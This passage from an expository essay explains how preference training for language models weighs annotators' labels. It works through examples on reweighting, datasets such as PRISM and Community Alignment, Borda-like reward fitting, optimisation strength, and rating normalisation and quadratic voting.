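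The 50 get a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the other 950 get 0.80/0.95, or 0.842. The weights still add up to 1,000, and the 50 now hold 200 of that, which is their 20%. The effective sample size is

1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²) ≈ 679,

so the correction costs as much precision as losing 321 annotators. Had the developer recruited only five people from the group, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be 116. With nobody from the group, the formula divides by zero.

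In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated annotators. Half of the simulated population was more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive, but the pool had three annotators per tweet from the first half and six from the second. The weights were therefore 1.5 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. Only the ratio matters, so they duplicated the first group's labels. This gave 12 labels per tweet, but the effective number was 8, fewer than the original 9.

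Classifiers trained on the uncorrected labels were badly calibrated, meaning that the probability they gave for a tweet being offensive did not match the share of people who found it offensive. The error grew as the two types disagreed more. Duplication reduced it to about the level of a representative pool. Accuracy hardly differed between the pools, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that half the population was underweighted. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, duplication did not improve calibration overall, though it seemed to help on tweets that divided annotators.

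The simulation was close to a best case, because the two types were the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew each person's type. In practice, reweighting helps only if the traits used to set the weights predict people's labels and the recruits from each group resemble the members who did not take part. Suppose the 950 recruits from the larger group represent it well, and 60% of them prefer direct answers to medical questions. In the smaller group only 30% do, but annotation work attracts its younger members, and 70% of its 50 recruits prefer direct answers. Across the whole population, 54% prefer direct answers. The raw pool gives an estimate of 60.5%, and reweighting moves it further from the true figure, to 62%.

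False answers about background have a similar effect. Eckman and colleagues note that annotators sometimes misreport their characteristics. If 10 of the 950 falsely claimed to belong to the smaller group, it would appear to have 60 members, each with a weight of 3.33, and those 10 would receive a sixth of the weight meant for the group.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis that found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. They recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, recruit by quota, and record annotators' backgrounds to balance assignments and reweight the feedback afterwards.

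Even people whose feedback has the right weight may never see an answer they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. When the researchers drew four answers at a time from each of 21 language models, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. If all four answers are secular, quadrupling a religious annotator's weight only gives that person more influence over which secular answer is preferred.

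### What two public datasets sampled

Two research datasets aimed to include a wider range of people. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with language models. They used census figures for age, ethnicity and gender to build matched samples for the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas meant to recruit similar numbers from each region of the world. The recruitment platform required at least 300 people for a census-matched sample. Two samples of that size make up 40% of the participants, while the two countries have about 5% of the world's population. All participants spoke English, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated.

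Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compared it with PRISM and with HH, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
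| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | None | 2 | 5 |

On average, each HH annotator supplied nearly 0.9% of the data, about 30 times the share of an annotator in Community Alignment. The balanced samples in Community Alignment contain 2,215 of its 3,603 annotators, so a developer who trains on the full dataset does not get that balance. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt. Each prompt in the other two datasets has one annotator. But Community Alignment covers only five countries, none of them in Africa.

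Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much the choice of participants affects model rankings. They ranked 21 models by participants' ratings, first overall and then by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Those models are long out of date, and some of the differences are noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could rank lower in one region because people there asked harder questions.

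They then ran a more direct test on the American sample by drawing random groups of people, selecting the model each group rated highest on average, and measuring how other people had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a poor model. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that served the population worse than those picked by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 White people seemed to do slightly better than representative groups on the population average, so a developer who looked only at that average would prefer them, but their choices left non-White people worse off.

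### Persons, languages or countries

Both datasets organise recruitment by country or region, which raises the question of whether countries themselves should have equal weight. If Italy and India had the same weight, each Italian would count for more than 20 Indians. Weighting by population avoids that but leaves small countries with almost none of the total weight. In 1946 the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed weighting each country by the square root of its population, which falls between these two methods.

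| Population | Equal weight per person | Equal weight per country | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 79.4% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| 25 million | 19.8% | 33.3% | 31.25% |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 33.3% | 6.25% |

The square roots are 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000, so the shares are 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16. Someone in the smallest country has 10 times the weight of someone in the largest, compared with 100 times if countries count equally.

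Penrose wanted to equalise each citizen's chance of deciding the final result. That chance falls with the square root of the number of voters (see the previous section), so a citizen of the largest country is a tenth as likely to decide the national vote as a citizen of the smallest. If the largest country has ten times the smallest's power in the vote among countries, citizens of both have the same chance of deciding the final result.

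A country's voting power can differ from its weight. With the weights in the table and a simple majority, the largest country wins every vote, and the 26 million people in the other countries have no power. Requiring 11 of the 16 votes gives Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which are not in the right proportions either. The method works better with many countries and a suitable quota. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski calculated that a quota of about 61.6% would make citizens' power nearly equal in the European Union, which had 27 members at the time.

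The argument also assumes that each country votes as a bloc, casting all its votes for whatever its majority prefers. Bloc voting can make the option that most people oppose win. Suppose 55% of people in the largest country prefer direct answers, but only 10% in each of the other two do. Across all three countries, 54% of people prefer cautious answers. With bloc voting and square-root weights, direct answers win by 10 votes to 6.

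A second assumption is that citizens decide independently, as if each tossed a fair coin. In a country of a million coin-tossers, the vote would fall within 0.1 percentage points of an even split 95% of the time, and even closer in larger countries. No two countries would differ noticeably on anything, so there would be no cultural differences for the weights to protect.

Real populations fit neither assumption well. Besides building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and between answers that emphasized security or self-expression. In every country, preferences clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations, so a single national answer would misrepresent many of them.

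Independence fails because people in the same country share languages, news and institutions, which push many of them in the same direction at once. The statistician Andrew Gelman, with Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi, examined real elections in "Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work" (2004) and found that evenly divided electorates are not typical and that weights should follow population to the power of about 0.9, rather than 0.5 (the square root). For the three countries above, that gives weights of 76.7%, 22.0% and 1.2%, which is close to equal weight per person.

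For a developer, the more basic problem is that pooled training has no national blocs. Each label enters the sum of penalties separately, so there is no national vote for a citizen to decide and nothing for square-root weights to correct. The weights would just give each label from a small country more influence than one from a large country. They could equalise power only if the developer first reduced each country's labels to one answer and then had the countries vote. A developer might still want to favour small countries to protect them, but that would need a separate justification. Otherwise, the person is the natural unit for pooled labels, with group or country weights used to correct for who was recruited.

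Languages are a different case because a model can behave differently in each one. In English, all 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some of the models moved towards traditional answers. A developer could therefore collect labels separately in Hindi and Italian and use each set only for answers in that language, without deciding how much weight to give Indians relative to Italians. This would not settle disagreements among people who share a language. Americans, Nigerians and many Indians use English, so a developer who trains one English-speaking model for them still has to decide how much weight to give each person's labels.

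## The voting rule hidden in preference training

After a developer decides how much each person's labels count, fitting the reward model still affects whose preferences win. Under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule would. This voting rule ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the other options.

Suppose 100 contributors compare three answers to the mole prompt: a direct answer (D), a cautious one (C), and a mixed one (M) that explains the likely cause and then recommends seeing a doctor. Of these, 55 rank D over M over C, and 45 rank M over C over D. Everyone labels every pair once, with a weight of 1.

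| Response | Preferred to D | Preferred to M | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| M | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

M has the highest Borda score, although 55 of the 100 people prefer D to it.

To see why the reward model agrees, consider the labels comparing a response y with another response z. Let p be the share of people who prefer y, and q the share that the reward model predicts. As before, a label pulls harder the less the reward model expected it, so the net pull on y's score is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. Fitting stops when the pulls on every response cancel out, so for each y

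average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for y. If each response also counts as tied with itself, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of the reward for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

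In the example, the fitted scores are 0 for C, 0.99 for D and 1.52 for M. The reward model predicts that people prefer M to D 63% of the time and M to C 82% of the time. The true figures are 45% and 100%. Both pairs average 72.5%, and the fit only has to match that average. Both individual predictions are wrong, and the model wrongly predicts that M beats D.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The ranking result assumes that the developer knows how people truly split on every pair of responses, that each response can have any score, and that a finite best fit exists. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, there is no finite fit, because that response's score rises without limit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result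 also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most widely used method that does without a reward model.

### How a third response changes the winner

If nobody had written C, D would have beaten M by 55 to 45 and scored 0.20 higher. With C in the comparisons, M scores 0.53 higher than D, although nobody has changed their mind about D and M. M's score rises because everyone prefers it to C, including the 55 who prefer D to M, and D's score falls because 45 people prefer C to it.

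Adding C, which is nobody's first choice, shifts control of the result from the larger group to the smaller one, even though every weight is still 1. Without C, the model would rank D first whether or not the 45 took part, and removing the 55 would change the winner. With C, removing the 55 leaves M on top, while removing the 45 puts D on top. The 55 could make D win again by falsely ranking M last, which would give D 0.55, C 0.50 and M 0.45.

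The result also depends on how often C appears. If the developer samples D and M equally often, M overtakes D once C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses. This dependence remains even with unlimited data. In one of Shirali and colleagues' constructed examples, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks higher.

To estimate how common such reversals might be, they took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much different groups valued each possible answer, then varied how often a developer would sample it. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed for 136 (9%). In half of the questions where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough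 to change it. These figures depend on an assumed model of how people choose, because the surveys recorded people's answers but not how much they valued each one.

### Near-duplicate responses

C could be a copy of M with one clumsy sentence. Everyone would still rank it just below M, as in the example, and M would beat D because the developer had also collected a slightly worse version of M. A comparison records which response someone preferred but not by how much, so beating a clumsy copy counts as much as beating a very different answer.

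Copies of a response can change which response wins, even if people like all the copies equally. If paraphrases of D are added to the original three responses, D ties with M once there are eight versions of D in total, and wins with nine. Each added version increases the share of M's comparisons that are against D, which most people prefer to M, and reduces the share against C, which M always beats.

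Language models often produce near-duplicates because their answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) proved that standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust to such copies and proposed weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region would then count for less. If nine versions of D shared the weight of one response, M would win again.

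The remedy requires the developer to choose a measure of how similar two responses are. The proof also assumes that preferences change gradually as responses change, so people should be almost evenly split between a response and a near-copy. A clumsy sentence that everybody notices breaks that assumption. If M and its clumsy copy shared one response's weight, M would still beat D, by 0.60 to 0.525.

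### Taking the majority first

Some developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. In the example, each 55–45 split becomes 100–0 in the reward model's training data. A response's Borda score is then the share of other responses it beats by majority, which is 1 for D, 0.5 for M and 0 for C. Ranking responses this way, by how many majority contests they win, is called the Copeland rule.

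D now wins whether or not C is present. Strictly speaking, these labels have no finite best fit, because they all mark D as best and the score gaps can keep growing. A small penalty on large scores makes the fit finite without changing the order.

Under this rule the 45 have no influence, since removing them wouldn't change the ranking. A step that looks like data cleaning has given control back to the 55. The rule also ignores the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split has the same effect as unanimity. In the earlier example with 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, each option wins one contest and all three get the same score. Training on all the labels would have put C first, because it follows the Borda rule, which awarded two points for first place and one for second.

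Taking a majority requires several labels for the same comparison, which OpenAI mostly lacked for InstructGPT, so its reward model was closer to Borda.

### How hard the developer optimises

The reward model's ranking alone does not determine how often users see each response. In the earlier 60/40 case, with only two responses, the score gap is ln 1.5. Suppose the starting model gives each response half the time. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a direct answer by exp(β × ln 1.5) = 1.5^β, where β is how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores.

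| Strength β | Direct answers | Cautious answers | Drop in direct answers if one of the 60 switches sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.04 points |

The weights alone are not enough to predict the result or each person's influence on it, because the same equally weighted labels can give a proportional result or near-total control by the majority. One person's influence first grows with β and then shrinks, so a developer who chooses a moderate β gives each of the 60 more influence than they would have under a proportional result.

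The starting model matters too. If it answered directly only 10% of the time, a strength of 1 would raise that to 14%, and a strength of 5 to 46%. For the majority to get its preferred answer half the time, the developer would need a strength of about 5.4. Borda scores therefore determine which responses gain most relative to the starting model, and a high-scoring response can remain rare if the starting model hardly ever produced it.

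With three responses, even a strength of 1 does not reproduce people's first choices. In the example with D, M and C, a model that started out equally likely to give each response would end up giving M 55% of the time, D 33% and C 12%. Only 45% of people rank M first, and nobody ranks C first. At a strength of 10, the model would give M more than 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues discuss research on this tendency, called preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates a model's answers on a few high-scoring responses and amplifies majority views.

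### Answering as a random labeller would

Users would get the same 60% shown in the table if, for each prompt, the developer drew one of the 100 contributors at random and gave the answer that person preferred. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, pooled training has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as answering each query the way a randomly drawn labeller would.

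Every query in the model offers two answers, which differ in features such as directness or length. The vector α lists those differences for a query. Another vector, θₙ, records how much person n values each feature, so n's gain from getting the first answer instead of the second is α·θₙ. The AI system has a vector θ of the same kind and picks the first answer with probability σ(α·θ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Its impact is

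ψ(θ) = average over queries of α × (σ(α·θ) − ½).

A system's impact, ψ, measures how much of each feature it delivers compared with choosing by coin toss. Person n's welfare is θₙ·ψ, so each person's welfare is the same under any two systems with the same impact.

The random-labeller result follows from how fitting works. Pooled training stops when the average of α × (label share − predicted probability) is zero, where the label share is the fraction of labels favouring the first answer. The impact therefore stays the same if label shares replace the predicted probabilities in its formula. The label share is also the probability that a randomly drawn labeller would choose the first answer.

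The trained system matches a random labeller on average but can differ on particular queries. Suppose half the queries are medical and half legal, and the two answers to each query differ only in directness, always by the same amount. Labellers choose the direct answer 60% of the time on medical queries and 80% on legal ones. A system with a single number for directness cannot tell the subjects apart, so it answers directly 70% of the time on both, whereas a random labeller would do so 60% and 80% of the time. The total amount of directness is the same, so anyone who values directness equally in both subjects is equally well off. Someone who wanted it only on legal questions would do worse under the trained system, but the model excludes such people unless its features distinguish law from medicine.

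The result therefore assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, which the trained system also uses. It assumes that users ask the same mix of queries as in the training data, that training has fully converged, and that the deployed system chooses answers with the probabilities it learned from the labels.

Stronger optimisation breaks the last assumption, so the result is compatible with the 98% in the table. With two responses and an even starting model, a strength of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and the system behaves like a random labeller. Higher strengths multiply θ by β. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that scaling up θ moves the system towards always giving the same answer to a given query. This helps people whose preferences mostly agree with θ and harms people whose preferences mostly oppose it. The random-labeller result describes how pooled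 training handles disagreement before any further optimisation, and it may not hold for a product that a developer has optimised strongly.

Training on pooled labels works like a lottery in which a labeller's chance of being drawn for a query equals their share of its labels, so someone who supplies more labels holds more tickets. If each labeller's share is the same for every query and people always choose the answer they prefer, pooled training amounts to a random dictatorship, a rule that picks one contributor by lottery and does what that person prefers. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

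In this framework, giving one person's label on one query slightly more weight changes total welfare in proportion to

(that person's choice probability − the system's probability) × (how much total welfare depends on that query).

After pooled training these effects average out to zero across all the labels, but if the weights maximised total welfare, each effect would be zero. In the 60/40 case, suppose everyone cares equally strongly and nearly always picks the answer they prefer. Extra weight for one of the 60 then raises total welfare in proportion to 0.4, and extra weight for one of the 40 lowers it in proportion to 0.6. The effects cancel out because 60 × 0.4 equals 40 × 0.6. Total welfare doesn't justify equal weights here, because a developer could raise it by shifting weight from the 40 to the 60, and could keep doing so until the model always gave the direct answer.

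Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the model to 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Pooled training, a random dictatorship and a rule that maximised total welfare each left some annotators worse off than a system choosing at random would have. The researchers reduced the chatbot responses to 15 features, and they do not claim that 15 are enough to capture what people want.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

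The labels do not show how much people's preferences vary in strength, and this distorts the reward model's scores even when the goal is only to learn the average preference. Suppose half of a population gains 2 points, on the reward model's scale, from response A over response B, and the other half is indifferent. The average gain is 1. If everyone gained 1, A would receive 73% of the labels. But the first half chooses A 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so A receives 69%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.80 instead of 1.

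Shirali and colleagues give an approximation for the error. If Δ is one person's gain from A over B and Δ̄ is the population average,

share choosing A ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) × Var(Δ),

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the gains across people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard training uses only the first term. When Δ̄ is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the share towards 50%. In the example, the variance is 1 and the formula gives 68.6%, close to the true 69.0%.

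A developer with anonymous labels cannot make this correction, because the same 69% would appear if everybody gained 0.80, and no amount of anonymous data can distinguish the two populations. The researchers prove that no M-estimator (a broad class that includes most practical training methods) can reliably recover the variance from such labels. A developer can estimate it by knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is, because the pairs show whether people who choose A tend to do so consistently.

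These errors can change the ranking as well as the size of the gaps. In another of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but the Borda rule ranks medium first. People choose medium over long only 50.3% of the time, so a developer would have to optimise very hard before users noticed much difference.

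If the developer has a label from every type of user on every comparison, it can recover the true average by using only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the example with A and B, both types choose A with probability 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44, and both choose B with probability 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06. The ratio of these probabilities, before rounding, is e², and dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the correct average gain of 1. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that trains the language model directly and learns the correct average must discard every comparison with disagreement. The method works because people choose somewhat randomly, so even opponents sometimes agree by chance. In the 60/40 case, where each side always votes for its preferred option, no comparisons would be left to train on.

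The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on chatbot data relabelled for three simulated types of user with different preferences about length. Standard reward modelling matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and the new method did so on 93.9%. The figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%. These gains are modest, and the researchers knew the users' types because they had invented them.

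### The most that labels can guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average welfare a training method can lose in the worst case because comparisons carry so little information. Halpern and colleagues summarise their results. Each person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η × the difference in reward). The number η measures how sharply choices follow rewards. The distortion of a method is

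best achievable average reward / average reward the method achieves,

in the worst case over all rewards that could have produced the observed preferences. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF produces a model that always gives the Borda winner. Its worst-case distortion is then at least about η when η is large, and at most proportional to η². The distortion grows with η because a higher η makes people's choices more consistent, which hides how much they care. At η = 10, someone who gains 0.5 from a response picks it 99.3% of the time, and someone who gains 1 picks it 99.995% of the time, so their labels look almost identical.

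Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, has a worst case of about η/2. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can improve on that, apart from terms that become negligible for large η. Instead of scoring responses, Nash learning sets up a game between two versions of the model that rewards each version when a random person prefers its response to the other's. The trained model is the equilibrium, where neither version could do better by answering differently. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the method keeps the same guarantee relative to other models that stay equally close to that starting point.

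If one response beats every other by majority, unpenalised Nash learning always gives that response. In the example with D, M and C, it gives D whether or not C is an option. When majorities form a cycle, it gives a mix of responses. For the 23 voters, A would appear 27% of the time, B 64% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%.

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee for average welfare, but in the 60/40 case it gives the direct answer every time, so the minority gets less than it does under pooled training at a strength of 1. The guarantee applies to the average and does not protect any particular group. It is also a poor guide to typical losses, because the worst case may involve rewards that no real population has.

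### When responses cannot have separate scores

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's score also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward model can therefore score one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. Under the Borda rule, the response everyone prefers always scores higher.

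Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* using one person and three responses. The reward model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of a response by a number and adds the results. Suppose the features are detail and accuracy, and the person cares a little about detail and a lot about accuracy. Response a is far more detailed than the other two. Responses b and c are nearly identical, but c is slightly more accurate and slightly less detailed. The person ranks a first, c second and b third.

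If the reward model's parameters have a fixed overall size, a larger parameter for one feature leaves less for the others. Two of the three comparisons involve a, and detail almost entirely determines them. The best fit therefore puts nearly all of the available size on detail and scores b above c, even though the only person who gave any labels preferred c to b. When several people disagree, a limit of this kind arises without anyone imposing it. Large parameters raise the training loss on disputed comparisons because they make the reward model assign a very low probability to one side's labels.

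More flexible reward models do not remove the problem completely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. For quadratic rewards, their counterexample needs only eight responses and two blocs of voters. One bloc has two thirds of the votes and the other has one third, and they disagree about every pair of responses except one.

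These failures are less alarming than they sound. The researchers choose the responses after fixing the size of the reward model, and a larger model might rank the same responses correctly. The two responses that the model misranks in these constructions are also nearly identical, so little welfare is at stake. And a large group of people will rarely be unanimous, which is partly why the paper treats its voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. But a developer with three principles would have good reason to worry if a response that was worse on all three could get a higher score.

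The researchers also find conditions under which training a linear reward model does respect unanimity. Roughly, the comparisons must cover every direction in feature space equally, and the two responses in each pair must always be the same distance apart. Even then, the model can overrule a consistent majority ranking, as the Borda rule does when it puts M above D. Real comparison data would not meet these conditions by accident, so a developer would have to select or reweight the pairs. Otherwise, labels on very different responses can affect the shared parameters more than labels on similar ones, and two contributors who label the same number of pairs can differ in influence because the developer showed them different pairs.

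## Strength of preference, rating scales and exaggeration

Ratings, unlike comparisons, can record how strongly people prefer a response. But when a developer averages them, people who use extreme numbers have more influence on the result than people who don't, even though everyone has the same weight.

Suppose five contributors rate an answer from 1 to 10. Four give it 1 and the fifth gives it 10. The mean is 2.8, but would have been 1 if the fifth person had agreed with the others. The median, which is the middle rating when they are sorted, is 1 either way. Each rating has a weight of 1/5 in the mean, so changing a rating moves the mean by a fifth of the change. Someone who only gives ratings from 4 to 6 can therefore move the mean by at most 0.4 points, while someone who uses the whole scale can move it by up to 1.8.

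The median removes the advantage of exaggerating because it ignores how far a rating is from the middle, but this means it also ignores real strength of feeling. If the answer slightly bored four people and gave the fifth medical information she badly needed, a median of 1 would not show how much it helped her.

### Putting ratings on a common scale

Another option is to keep the ratings but rescale them. Suppose three contributors score two answers.

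| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 10 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 1 | 0 |
| Total of raw scores | 2 | 10 |
| Total after rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ana outweighs the other two when the developer adds up raw scores, and loses to them after rescaling.

This method is range normalisation, which replaces each score with

(score − person's lowest score) / (person's highest score − person's lowest score).

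Variance normalisation instead uses

(score − person's mean score) / (standard deviation of the person's scores),

where the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. The two methods always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose there are five answers. Ana gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the rest, while Ben gives 10 to two and 0 to three. Range normalisation reduces both people's gaps to 1. Their standard deviations are 4 and 4.9, so variance normalisation gives Ana a gap of 2.5 and Ben a gap of 2.04. Ana has more effect on the one answer she cares about, which makes up for having no effect on the choice among the other four.

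The philosophers Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively argue for variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They developed the argument for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to take several into account. Each theory measures value in its own units, and the theories provide no way to convert one unit into another. People's preferences raise the same problem. Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, but these facts alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference is twice as strong as his.

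The economist Amartya Sen objected that range normalisation is no more symmetrical than other ways of choosing the units, such as giving each person's worst option 0 and making the scores of all their options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore look for the method that gives every theory "equal say", which they define formally in two ways. Under reasonable assumptions, both definitions lead to variance normalisation, whereas each rival method follows from at most one of them.

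Equal say could mean that everyone's scores are equally far from indifference, where indifference means giving every option the same score. The normalisation this requires depends on how distance is measured. Equalising the largest deviation from the nearest uniform score gives range normalisation, while equalising the root-mean-square deviation gives variance normalisation.

Equal say could also mean an equal effect on decisions. Suppose a developer chooses between two randomly drawn options by adding up scores, and one person's scores for them differ by d. That person tips the decision if everyone else's total scores favour the other option by less than d. For small d, the chance of this is proportional to d, so giving people equal chances means equalising their average d. A person who tips the decision gains d, so their expected gain is proportional to d². Equalising expected gains therefore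 means equalising each person's average d², which is twice the variance of that person's scores.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say that their arguments are relevant to people as well as theories. The arithmetic and the problem of arbitrary units carry over, but the assumption that every theory scores every possible option does not, because a contributor may rate only a few dozen answers. If those answers happened to be very similar, the contributor's ratings would have a small standard deviation, and rescaling would inflate them. Unlike theories, people can also lie about their scores.

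### Does rescaling erase real differences?

Ana may have had skin cancer, while Ben and Carl are only curious about moles. Her gap of 10 and their gaps of 1 would then be accurate, and rescaling would discard the most important information.

One reply is that we can't tell this from the numbers, because Ana would give the same scores if she cared no more than Ben and simply liked big numbers. A developer with other evidence that the answer matters more to Ana could give her extra weight because she has more at stake. That is a moral choice, which a later section discusses.

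A better reply is to rescale each person's ratings once, across all the decisions they face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this the broad version of normalisation, and prefer it to the narrow version, which rescales separately for each decision. Suppose Ana's gap is 9 points on a medical prompt and 1 point on a question of tone, while Ben's and Carl's gaps are 1 and 9, and they disagree with her on both. Narrow rescaling turns every gap into 1, so Ben and Carl win both decisions by 2 to 1. Broad rescaling preserves the ratio between each person's gaps, so Ana wins the medical prompt by 9 to 2 and the others win on tone by 18 to 1. Even if Ben and Carl had used numbers a tenth as large, broad rescaling would give the same results.

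Narrow rescaling has other problems. With two options, it amounts to a majority vote, so it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It can also make everyone worse off over several decisions. Suppose a developer considers three changes, each of which gives two contributors 1 point and takes 10 from the third, with a different loser each time. After narrow rescaling, every change passes by two to one, and everyone ends up 8 points worse off. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, makes a similar objection to variance normalisation for moral theories, which can recommend a set of choices that is worse than the opposite set according to every theory. In the developer's case, a single fixed scale for each person avoids the problem, because each change then totals −8 and fails.

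Even broad rescaling gives someone who cares more than other people about everything the same total say as someone who hardly cares about any of it.

### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting lets people show which issues matter most to them but limits how strong a preference they can express. Each voter receives a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four.

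The first vote on an issue costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the tenth 19. If every vote cost 1 credit, a voter who cared slightly more about medical answers than about tone would do best to spend everything on medical answers. With rising prices, the voter should stop buying medical votes when the next one would add too little for its price. Someone who cares twice as much about one issue as another should buy about twice as many votes on it, if a vote is equally likely to matter on both. A voter with 100 credits whose preferences are in the ratio 3 to 4 would buy 6 votes for 36 credits and 8 votes for 64.

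Quadratic voting is closely related to variance normalisation. The squares of each person's votes add up to 100, so people who vote in proportion to their preferences on a series of two-option issues in effect do the broad rescaling themselves, giving everyone's preferences the same total variance. Voters still have an incentive to move votes from issues they care about to issues where they expect a close result.

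Equal influence also depends on equal budgets. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members make decisions by voting with tokens recorded on a blockchain, often give them one vote per token. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes an alternative, square-root voting, in which a member's voting power on a decision is the square root of the number of tokens they hold. The paper distinguishes this from funding schemes in which people spread tokens over several projects.

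Suppose 20 out of 100 people each hold 16 times as many tokens as each of the other 80, which gives the 20 a combined 80% of the tokens. If each person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, each of the 20 has only 4 times as many votes as each of the others, and their combined share of the votes is 50%. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) notes that quadratic voting reduces richer participants' advantage but still leaves them with more power. It also lists protection against fake accounts as a benefit, because votes cost tokens. But each extra vote costs more than the last, so people can get more votes by splitting their tokens between accounts. A hundred tokens buy 10 votes in one account and 20 votes when split equally across four, so the organiser has to check that each voter is a different person.

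### The Inclusive AI experiments

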